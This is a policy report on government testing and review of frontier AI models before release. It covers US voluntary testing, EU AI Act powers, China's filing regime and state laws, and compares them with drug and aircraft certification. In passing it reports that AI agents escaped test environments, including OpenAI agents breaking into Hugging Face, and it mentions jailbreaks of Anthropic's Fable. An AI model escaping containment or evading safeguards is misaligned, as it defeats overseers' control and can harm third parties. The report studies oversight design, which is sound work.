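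At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. According to S&P Global, Kessler replied that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict the models of developers who ignore the June executive order, and that companies now know this. His answer is probably the best on-the-record support for critics who see a threat behind the voluntary framework. It also suggests that the letter may affect later reviews mainly by making developers start them.

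### Why testing before launch did not prevent the suspension

Anthropic had done most of what developers are expected to do under a voluntary system. Two governments had access to Fable before its release, but the decisive information seems to have come from other companies afterwards. Kessler's denial leaves some doubt about this, but the calls began on Thursday and the letter arrived on Friday. The government chose to act, but outsiders' complaints appear to have determined when it did, a pattern McCubbins and Schwartz called "fire-alarm" oversight.

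Before Fable's launch, UK AISI got past its safeguards by a method that sounds at least as worrying as Amazon's, and the launch went ahead. More people look for weaknesses once a model is public, and some will try things that a small team did not. But the harder problem was that developers and officials had not agreed how bad a jailbreak must be before anyone delays or withdraws a model.

Anthropic acknowledged this gap and proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria: how much they add to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how little effort they need, and how easy they are to find. Amazon's technique would presumably score low on the first criterion. A scale that developers write for themselves deserves some suspicion, but officials had no public scale.

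Anthropic also promised to give government partners earlier access to major new models and their safeguards, and to assign technical staff to help with the tests. Earlier access should give officials more time, but they still depend on Anthropic to start the process.

### Testing models that are already public

CAISI can test an open-weight model without anyone's consent. To test GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, CAISI staff downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and ran them on CAISI's own cloud servers, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Because they did not use Z.ai's online service, the company had no opportunity to refuse and probably no way of knowing about the test.

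In September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models* reports that the American models did better in nearly every category and solved over 20 per cent more of the software and cybersecurity tasks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in NIST's press release that "American AI dominates", so the department evidently used the results for more than safety. CAISI's later reports are more restrained.

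The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI (2026) published on 1 May, illustrates the method. CAISI ran the model on nine benchmarks in five fields, from cybersecurity to mathematics, and combined the results using a technique from educational testing. The technique treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as an exam question with a difficulty δ. The probability that a model solves a task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it, and the chance rises as ability exceeds difficulty. Fitting this formula to the results places models on a single scale even if they did not all take the same tests.

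DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 on this scale and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds are more than ten times DeepSeek's. CAISI concluded that DeepSeek was about eight months behind the American frontier, whereas the benchmarks DeepSeek chose had suggested about two months. CAISI's estimate is more believable because it committed to its benchmarks in advance and some of them were not public. The discrepancy is a fair argument against relying on what developers report about themselves.

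| Model | Date of assessment | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Behind four US models in nearly every category |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | About 8 months behind the US frontier overall |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | July 2026 | Similar to a US model from December 2025 overall, and to one from February 2026 in cyber capability |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI), tested with UK AISI | July 2026 | Above GLM-5.2 but well below the leading US models in cyber capability |
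| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | By October 2026 | About 4 months behind leading US systems |

The last row comes from The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, which reports that NIST called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity yet released. Some estimates cover general ability and others only cyber capability, so the rows don't form a clean trend. UK AISI (2026) has a more consistent series for cyber capability alone. It found that the best open-weight model trailed the closed frontier by 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025, and by 4 to 7 months in June 2026.

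Closed models are harder to test without permission. A government can open an account like any other customer, but it gets the version with all the safeguards on. To compare capabilities, CAISI used versions of the American models with some safeguards disabled, which it presumably needed the developers' cooperation to get. CAISI can therefore test a Chinese open-weight model at any time, but it has to ask American companies for comparable access to their closed models.

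But a government can test an open-weight model in this way only because anyone can download it. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, and CAISI (2026) finished its assessment 22 days later, on 8 July. CAISI found that the model never refused to help on ten tasks that involved developing software exploits, and warned that anyone running the model can remove whatever safeguards it has. By then nobody could recall the weights. Even warning users would be difficult, since the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in November that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use was hard to track. The tests are still useful to buyers, and people who defend computer networks can use them to estimate how long they have before a frontier capability becomes free to download.

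The closest CAISI has come to testing an open-weight model before release is its assessment of Kimi K3. Moonshot AI made the model available as an online service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI released their results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The testers had the model attack a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. In a separate test with 41 known browser vulnerabilities, it never managed to run its own code on the target, while the strongest models did so for about 20 of the vulnerabilities.

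These results were fairly reassuring, and they came four days before the deadline for releasing the weights. Neither agency could have ordered Moonshot to wait, even if the results had been alarming.

### What a government needs in order to act first

Officials can start a review before release only if they know the model exists, have a legal right to use it, employ people who can test it, and can delay the release if the results are bad. So far, developers have supplied most of this.

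| Model | How officials knew about it | How they got access | Who could delay release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Anthropic told them | Anthropic provided it | Anthropic, or Commerce if its reading of export law is correct |
| Kimi K3's weights | Moonshot AI announced its plans | An online version was already public | Moonshot AI |
| An American model whose developer tells nobody | They don't | CAISI has no right to demand it | The developer |

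A legal right of access would not help with models that officials do not know about, because they would not know whom to ask. Regulators who can call in foreign investments for review have the same difficulty with deals that nobody reports. For models that officials do know about, the European Commission has statutory powers that CAISI and UK AISI lack.

Staffing may be the most immediate constraint in the United States. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. The administration hired a director in April and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, left after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*), and the head of NIST has been filling in. The center is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and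 Standards for Super Intelligence.

The Associated Press reported in November that the center had stopped publishing its research. This seems inconsistent with the finding on GLM-5.3, so the stoppage may apply only to some kinds of report. Two unnamed former officials also said that the White House had asked staff to report informally to one of its offices. If so, the center might get more money and attention, but people could more easily suspect it of favoritism in choosing which models to examine. That matters more when officials choose the models than when they test whatever developers send them.

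The power to delay is the least settled of the four. Commerce could in principle have sent its letter before 9 June, because the letter applies to exports and does not require a product to be on sale. Such a letter would have little force against a Chinese company that publishes its weights. Z.ai itself held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it strengthened its controls, after judging that the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

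Delay is also much less disruptive before a launch than after it. Before a launch, customers have not yet built anything on the model, but Fable's users had three days to start. The British MP Tom Tugendhat complained that dozens of hospitals and companies in Britain lost access overnight, some in the middle of vital research.

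## What do the binding rules now in force require developers to bring forward?

By December 2026, the European Union, China and California all had binding rules for developers of powerful AI models, and New York's were due to take effect on 1 January 2027. These rules require developers to come forward, which partly solves the problem of officials not knowing whom to ask. But developers mostly have to hand over documents rather than models. Of these governments, only China's routinely tests models before the public can use them, and its officials mainly check whether the models' answers are politically and socially acceptable.

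### When a developer must notify the European Commission

The EU's AI Act has stricter rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly those capable enough to do harm on a large scale. Under Article 51, a model is in this category if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers.

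A common rule of thumb estimates the number of operations as 6 × parameters × tokens, where tokens are the word fragments a model processes during training. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens would need about 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the threshold. With 8 trillion tokens, the same model would need 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations and fall just under it.

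Under Article 52, the provider (the company that puts the model on the market) must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition, or of it becoming known that the model will meet it. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, a copy of the Act's explanatory text, explains that companies know roughly how large a training run will be because they allocate computing power well before it starts.

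Notice can therefore be due long before release. If a developer commits on 1 March to a run that will clearly pass the threshold, and plans to release the model in November, its notice is due by 15 March. CAISI and UK AISI cannot count on hearing about a model eight months before release. But the notice only has to contain the information needed to show that the model meets the condition, which could be little more than an estimate of computing power. It need not include the model or any test results.

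The developer can also argue in its notice that its model poses no systemic risk despite meeting the condition. If the Commission rejects the argument as too weak, the model stays in the category.

The duty depends on a model's capabilities, and the computing threshold only creates a presumption about them. A developer that trained an unusually capable model with 5 × 10²⁴ operations should therefore notify the Commission too. In practice, the developer would have to judge for itself whether its model matched the best in the world, and it could easily decide that it didn't. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect better algorithms and hardware.

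Publishing the weights does not remove the duty. The Act excuses open-source developers from some paperwork, but this exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, according to the Commission's guidelines, in a copy on PPC Land (2025). Developers that put a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to bring it into compliance.

### What the Commission can do if nobody notifies it

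If the Commission learns of a model with systemic risk that its developer has not reported, it can designate the model on its own initiative. It can also designate a model below the computing threshold, using criteria in an annex to the Act that include the model's size, benchmark results and number of users. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months but must give new reasons.

A scientific panel of 60 independent experts can prompt the Commission to examine a model. Under Article 90, the panel may send a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must give reasons and name a contact at the company. A simple majority of the panel's members must also vote for it, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), which means at least 31 experts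 if every seat is filled. That is a fairly high bar, given that the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert but does not have to.

Other people can raise concerns too. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced a secure tool for whistleblowers who work with AI providers. The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains that companies building products on someone else's model can complain that its developer has broken the rules. Those companies normally see a model only once it is available to them, so a warning before release is much more likely to come through the whistleblower tool.

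Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. The Commission does not appear to have published one, and it has not announced any designation. Outsiders such as competitors and researchers therefore have no list to help them check which developers have notified the Commission and catch any that failed to.

### Requests for documents and access to models

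The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Article 91 gives the Commission its mildest formal power, which is to request the technical documents that the Act requires developers to keep and any other information it needs to judge whether they are complying. A request must state its legal basis, purpose and a deadline.

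The Commission can go further under Article 92 and evaluate the model itself, after consulting a board of member states' representatives. It needs one of two grounds:

- The documents and answers it has received are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying.
- It wants to investigate systemic risks at EU level, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel.

To evaluate a model, the Commission can demand access to it through an API or other technical means, including source code. It can appoint independent experts to do the testing. CAISI and UK AISI have no power to demand access. As recently as May 2026, before the Commission's power was enforceable, it also depended on companies volunteering access, as The Decoder reported in *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

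If the results are bad, Article 93 lets the Commission request that the developer reduce the risk or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Commission can also make a developer's own promises binding and close the matter.

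Developers do not need approval under these rules. Once they have notified the Commission of a model, they can launch it without waiting for a reply, and the Commission has no deadline for reviewing anything. A model could therefore go on sale months after notification without any review, and no one would have broken the law.

### What the Code of Practice adds before release

The AI Act is vague about how a developer should show that it has dealt with systemic risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, provides much of the detail. Signing is voluntary. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, a developer that does not sign must still comply with the Act, and the AI Office expects it to address the same points in another way.

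A company that signs the safety and security chapter promises to write a "Model Report" before it puts a model with systemic risk on the market. The report describes the model, the company's risk assessment and safeguards, and why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. The company must give the AI Office access to the report by launch. A company acting in good faith can send an interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later.

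The AI Office therefore learns much more from this report than from the notification, but it may not receive the report until launch day. It would then have little chance to find a mistake before customers start using the model. The Code's main effect before release is probably on the company, which has to write down its reasoning knowing that a regulator will read it.

The Code also includes a commitment to use outside evaluators, with exceptions, for example when a company cannot find qualified ones. The developer chooses and hires the evaluators, so this is not government testing. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen, who is responsible for the AI Act, told reporters in Lisbon that the Act obliges developers of very capable models to have external experts test them, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Her description goes slightly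 further than the Act's wording, which requires developers to evaluate their models and try to break them but does not say that outsiders must do it.

### The first requests, and models still in testing

The AI Office used its new powers within a month. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers of AI models, dates the first requests for information to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The Office sent one set of questions about safety, security, external evaluation and monitoring after launch, and another to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

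These letters were titled "Simple request for information", which is slightly misleading. According to Mondaq, companies do not have to answer a simple request about certain AI systems that the AI Office supervises. But under Article 91, the provider of a general-purpose model "shall supply" the information and can be fined if it does not.

The Commission then turned to a series of incidents in which AI agents had escaped from test environments. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July during a test. On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions, including how many incidents had happened and which had affected Europe. According to ECO, Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. A duty to report does little about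 incidents that a company misses, and she added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing.

It is unclear whether the Act applies to these incidents. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question in October because the models were still in testing, and the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A Commission official told Punto Informatico (*Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*) that the Commission would not apply the rules during the test phase, but they would apply if a model got out and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

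The official's reading has some support in the text, because the exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions". But that phrase was presumably written for deliberate trials, not escapes, and the companies could contest the official's reading in court. For pre-deployment review, the disputed part matters less than the official's concession that the rules do not apply during testing. If that is right, the Commission probably cannot use Article 92 to demand access to a model that is still contained in a laboratory a month before launch, even if the developer notified the Commission about the model long ago.

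The European Commission's *General FAQ* counts a model as "on the market" if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. An unreleased model that runs a developer's customer service would seem to qualify. A developer whose researchers use an unreleased model to help design the next one could argue that the model does not qualify, although Kwon and Casper worry most about this kind of internal deployment.

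The Commission had not announced any evaluation under Article 92 by early December. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, though the decision could slip to January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

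The AI Office is also still working out how some evaluations should be done. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November, invited experts to a January 2027 workshop on "embedded evaluations", in which independent evaluators work inside a company for an extended period with access similar to an employee's. The questions included whether these evaluators should see internal-only models and who should judge their qualifications.

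For now, much depends on what developers choose to tell the Commission. Civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers made this complaint in an open letter, summarized in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). They want the EU to be able to verify what companies claim about computing power and test results. This seems right, since a developer that understates the size of its training run currently avoids the notification duty and gives officials little reason to suspect it.

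### China's filing system

China regulates services offered to the public, so a developer's duties depend on what it does with a model rather than how much computing power it used. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023, cover companies that offer AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. If a service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capacity", the provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities. Officials interpret this phrase broadly enough to include most public chatbots.

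The company applies to the provincial branch of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The application includes a report on the company's own security assessment, information about its training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. Provincial officials check the documents and put questions to the model themselves. They then pass the application to the national CAC for a final decision.

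TC260-003, a technical document from 2024, explains how companies should test themselves. They need a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90 per cent of the answers in a random sample must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of a sample it ought to answer. The 5 per cent limit stops a company from passing with a model that refuses everything. A national standard with a similar approach followed in November 2025.

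Most of the 31 risks concern what the model says, such as content that undermines state power, discriminates against a group or reveals private information. Chinese officials therefore test for quite different things than CAISI does. A model that is very good at breaking into computer networks could probably pass if it gave acceptable answers to political questions.

In practice, this process is an approval requirement for public services, the only one among the rules discussed here. Its Chinese name, *bei'an*, means putting something on record, which suggests a simple notification, but companies generally wait for the CAC's decision before they open a chatbot to the public. Baidu, for example, opened its Ernie Bot to everyone on 31 August 2023, after receiving clearance.

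The CAC had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024 and 346 by the end of March 2025, and the total has grown since. These numbers do not show how many frontier models it has examined, because many of the services are small or specialized. A company building an app on a model that has already been through the process usually needs only a lighter registration with local officials.

The Interim Measures exclude companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so internal use is not covered, however capable the model. Publishing weights for download also seems not to be covered, because the developer is not itself providing a service. A Chinese company that publishes its weights will often run a public chatbot on the same model, and the chatbot needs clearance. But the filing is for the chatbot, and the CAC's tests of its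 answers do little to show what someone could do with the weights after removing the safeguards.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", which have trained or started training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold. Its heaviest duties apply to large frontier developers, whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

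A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. Before or when it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a report summarizing its risk assessment and disclosing how far outside evaluators were involved.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. Unusually, this duty covers models that a company may never release. Officials could learn from a summary that a powerful internal model exists, but they would be relying on the company's own account of its dangers.

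*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the approach as trusting companies to design and disclose their safety practices while giving government bodies the means to verify their claims. It also says that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. SB 53 does not require any state agency to test a model before release. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, including a false statement about catastrophic risk, but someone first has to discover that the statement was false.

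New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, follows a similar model. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours, a much shorter deadline than California's usual one. The state is also setting up an office to oversee these developers, who were due to begin registering in November 2026. A register would give officials a list of companies to question, even if it did not show what they were building.

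Ziosi's report includes Illinois's law, SB 315, among the frameworks that SB 53 inspired. Like the California and New York laws, SB 315 does not require developers to submit unreleased models to a government tester. A developer could comply with all three laws without anyone else running its model before launch, unless it also chose to work with CAISI.

### The federal duty that lasted until 2025

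The United States once had its own reporting requirement for developers. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, used the Defense Production Act to make companies developing very powerful models report to the Commerce Department. Until the department set a different threshold, this applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences.

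Companies had to report ongoing or planned training, how they protected model weights from theft, and the results of their own tests for dangerous capabilities. Officials could therefore have learned about a model before it was trained. But the order did not require companies to hand over the model for testing or wait for permission. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but it never finalized the rule.

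President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The voluntary arrangements with CAISI continued, but the Commerce Department lost a source of information that did not depend on companies' willingness to cooperate, and Executive Order 14409 did not restore it.

The table includes the revoked federal duty for comparison.

| Rule | Who moves first | What they must send | Must release wait for an answer? | What can follow if they send nothing |
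|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU notification | The developer | Information showing that the model meets the systemic-risk condition | No | The Commission can designate the model and fine the developer |
| EU Code of Practice | A developer that has signed | A Model Report, normally by launch | No | The Commission can demand the information under the Act |
| EU information request or evaluation | The Commission | Documents and answers, or access to the model | No | A fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover |
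| China's filing system | The company offering a public service | A security assessment, supporting documents and access for testing | Yes, in practice | Officials can order the company to suspend the service |
| California's SB 53 | The developer | A public report by launch, plus incident reports and summaries of internal risks to the state | No | A penalty of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The developer | A public safety framework and incident reports to the state | No | A financial penalty |
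| US Executive Order 14110, revoked in 2025 | The developer | Training plans, security measures and its own test results | No | Possible penalties under the Defense Production Act |

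## How does review work where a company must apply before it may sell?

A company that wants to sell a new medicine in the United States must first get approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Aircraft designs need approval from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and exporters of some encryption products must file a request with the Commerce Department. These rules lead almost every company that wants to sell to apply, including companies the agency has never heard of. But the company chooses when to apply and produces most of the evidence, so an agency can approve a product without understanding an important part of it.

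Congress introduced review before sale for medicines after a mass poisoning. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for throat infections, after checking its flavor, appearance and fragrance but not whether it was poisonous. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes similar regulation for AI, reports that the liquid contained a toxic compound used as antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. The next year Congress required companies to give the FDA evidence of safety before they sold a new drug. However, the FDA had only 60 days to object, and if it did nothing the company could go ahead. This automatic permission is called deemed clearance.

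Thalidomide, a sedative that causes birth defects, nearly reached the American market through deemed clearance. The company with the US rights applied in 1960. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, repeatedly found the application incomplete, which each time restarted the 60-day period after which the drug could be sold by default. While the application was pending, the company gave tablets to more than 1,000 doctors to try on their patients, which required no permission. *Certified Safe* puts the number of affected births in the United States at 17. In 1962 Congress required companies to prove that their drugs worked and to wait for the FDA's actual approval before selling them. The FDA also gained control over trials, so a company can no longer distribute a new drug this way before any review. An AI developer can still do much the same by giving an unreviewed model to selected partners.

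### Starting human trials

A company can discover a compound and test it on animals without telling the FDA, but it must file an investigational new drug application before giving the compound to people. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Investigational New Drug Application* allows the human trial to begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application, unless the FDA orders a delay, called a clinical hold.

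FDA staff can put an early trial on hold if participants would face an unreasonable and significant risk, if the doctors running it are not qualified, or if the company has sent too little information to judge the risk. They can give the order by telephone but must explain it in writing within 30 days. Once the company answers the objections, the FDA has 30 days to reply. This time the company can't treat silence as permission and must wait until the FDA lifts the hold.

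Trials usually have three phases:

- Phase 1 typically involves 20 to 80 people. It examines how the body handles the drug and what side effects appear as the dose rises.
- Phase 2 tests whether the drug works against a particular disease, usually in no more than several hundred patients.
- Phase 3 involves several hundred to several thousand people and gathers the evidence on benefits and risks that the FDA will need for its decision.

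The company may not sell or test-market the drug during the trials. After phase 2, it can ask to meet FDA officials and agree on a plan for phase 3. If it follows that plan, the FDA presumes that the studies were designed well enough to support approval, unless a significant scientific development changes that. AI developers have no comparable assurance and, as the Foundation for American Innovation complained, don't know what evidence would satisfy officials.

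The first review of a drug comes before anyone takes it, which may be years before it goes on sale. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a review before a developer's own staff start using a model, but most current government testing comes later.

### Applying to sell a medicine

The company decides when it has enough evidence to apply, but it can't submit only the favorable trials. In explaining one of its rules, the FDA said that an application must report every investigation of the drug that the company sponsored, along with any other relevant information the company has obtained from any source.

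The Code of Federal Regulations' *FDA Action on Applications and Abbreviated Applications* sets the timetable. If an application arrived on 1 March 2027, the main steps would be:

- By 30 April, 60 days later, the FDA decides whether the application is complete enough to review. If so, it "files" the application. If not, the company can ask for a meeting and then insist that the FDA review the application anyway, which is called filing "over protest".
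- The FDA then has 180 days, until 27 October, to finish its review. If it is not ready to approve the drug, it sends a "complete response letter". The company can fix the problems, withdraw the application or ask for a hearing.

Reviews can take longer than this. *Certified Safe* gives a range of 6 to 10 months, and the FDA and the company can agree to adjust the length of the first review. If the FDA is late, the company still has to wait, because it may not market a new drug until the FDA approves it. This default is the opposite of the one for a first human trial, perhaps because far more people take a drug once it is on sale.

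FDA staff usually examine the results of a company's trials rather than repeat them. They also question the company and can send inspectors to check what it has reported. CAISI runs its own tests on AI models but has no right to see the results of the developer's tests. An FDA reviewer depends more on the company's honesty but sees years of results, whereas CAISI may have a few weeks with a model. If information is missing, a drug company can't sell its product until it provides it, but an AI developer can leave CAISI's questions unanswered and launch anyway.

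### How an aircraft design gets its certificate

The FAA approves a new aircraft design by issuing a type certificate. The manufacturer discusses the design with the FAA and then applies. The two agree on which safety rules apply and how the manufacturer will show that the design meets them, including through ground and flight tests. Once the FAA is satisfied, it issues the certificate, and the manufacturer can build and sell aircraft of that design.

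A manufacturer that modifies an existing design can apply to amend the certificate it already has, and can often follow older safety rules for the parts it hasn't changed much. Boeing used this route for the 737 MAX. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the MAX was the twelfth derivative of an aircraft the FAA first certified in 1967.

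The FAA also delegates much of the checking to manufacturers. At Boeing, employees called authorized representatives decide on the FAA's behalf whether parts of a design comply with the rules. Without them the FAA would need many more engineers, and Boeing's staff presumably know its aircraft better than outsiders. The drawback is that they are judging their own employer's work.

*Certified Safe* calls the FAA's process remarkably successful, citing only two deaths in US commercial aviation between 2010 and 2024, with over ten million flights a year. That record is excellent, but it isn't quite the right measure of certification because it leaves out deaths on FAA-certified designs flown by foreign airlines. These include the 346 people who died on two 737 MAX aircraft flown by Indonesian and Ethiopian airlines.

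### What the FAA did not know about the 737 MAX

The first of these aircraft, operated by Lion Air, crashed on 29 October 2018, and the second, operated by Ethiopian Airlines, on 10 March 2019. In both, a faulty sensor triggered flight-control software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots could no longer recover. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times.

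Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Most pilots did not know about the software, which moved part of the tail without a command from them. MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the aircraft meets the oncoming air.

The House committee traced the problem to 2013, when Boeing staff decided not to emphasize MCAS as a new function because they feared that doing so would raise costs and lead to more certification work and pilot training. One of the authorized representatives agreed, and the committee found no evidence that the representative told the FAA. Boeing also failed to classify MCAS as safety-critical, a classification that would have attracted closer scrutiny.

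The Department of Transportation oversees the FAA, and its inspector general also investigated and published a timeline of the certification (Department of Transportation OIG, 2020). According to The National, which cited a copy seen by Reuters, Boeing had presented MCAS as a modification of an existing system, with limited range and use, so it was "not an area of emphasis".

Boeing later made MCAS more powerful so that it could also act at low speeds. FAA test pilots knew about this change, but the people at the agency who most needed the information did not have it. The FAA engineer who reviewed the system's safety assessment did not know when he recommended letting Boeing oversee it, The Columbian reported. Key certification engineers and the officials who approve the level of pilot training also told the inspector general that they had not known, according to AIN (2020).

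Other information arrived late or never arrived:

- An analysis of possible failures described the loss of an angle-of-attack sensor as potentially "catastrophic" but accepted the risk as extremely remote. The FAA never received it.
- Boeing gave the FAA its formal risk assessments of MCAS in November 2016 and January 2017, more than four years into a five-year process. FAA managers said that it wasn't unusual for manufacturers to send safety assessments near the end.
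- In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and found the situation "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing did not share the result, and no rule required it to.

A drug company with a trial result as bad as Boeing's simulator result would have to include it in its application. Boeing had no such duty under the FAA's rules, even though it needed the agency's approval just as much.

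The FAA originally reserved the right to review MCAS itself but delegated final approval to Boeing late in the process. Its certification engineers did not review the software in detail until after the Lion Air crash, when some of them first saw how it fully worked, according to Insurance Journal (2020).

The authorized representatives were supposed to prevent this sort of gap, but the House committee found four instances in the MAX program where they failed to represent the FAA's interests. In 2016, one representative raised concerns inside Boeing about repeated MCAS activation and faulty sensor data but did not report them to the FAA. In a Boeing survey that year, 39 per cent of the representatives who responded said they felt "undue pressure", and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

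Investigators described the failure differently. The House report, which the committee's Democratic staff wrote, accused Boeing of a "culture of concealment" and the FAA of grossly insufficient oversight. In a second report, in February 2021, the Department of Transportation OIG found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. It attributed a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS to limitations in the FAA's guidance and communication gaps, among other things. Both accounts are plausible, and the OIG's is more troubling for anyone designing a similar system for AI. Boeing had a commercial reason to play down MCAS, and the FAA's process allowed the company to withhold much of the relevant information.

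### What Congress changed in 2020

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The Act requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical features, including any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew. A manufacturer that knowingly fails to do so can face a civil penalty. The FAA must also check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates approval of a critical design feature.

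Other provisions require the FAA to approve manufacturer employees newly selected to work on its behalf, and prohibit the manufacturer from interfering with their work. These reforms address the MCAS failures fairly directly, although the FAA still relies on the manufacturer's own employees.

The FAA has been slower to change its rules for modified aircraft. Two of the 14 recommendations that the Department of Transportation OIG made in 2021 were still open in mid-2026. One is for the FAA to update its rule on changed products to deal with new technology in existing designs. Gates (2021), in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform*, quoted the inspector general's conclusion that "much work remains".

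Modified AI models could cause similar trouble. Developers often update existing models, and a developer could describe a substantial new capability as a minor change to a model that officials have already tested. Officials would then have to decide whether to believe the description before they knew much about the update.

### Encryption exports and the 30-day wait

BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, applies a lighter system to encryption exports. An exporter needs either a license or a "license exception". BIS's *License Exceptions* defines an exception as an authorization to export, under stated conditions, something that would otherwise need a license. The main exception for encryption, ENC, has conditions that vary by product.

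| Type of product | What the company must do before exporting | What it must report later |
|---|---|---|
| More sensitive products, such as network infrastructure and unpublished encryption source code | File a classification request | Its sales, twice a year |
| Certain components and specialized products | File a classification request, then wait 30 days for countries outside a list of favored ones | Depends on the product |
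| Most other products that ENC covers | Classify the product itself | A list of products, once a year |

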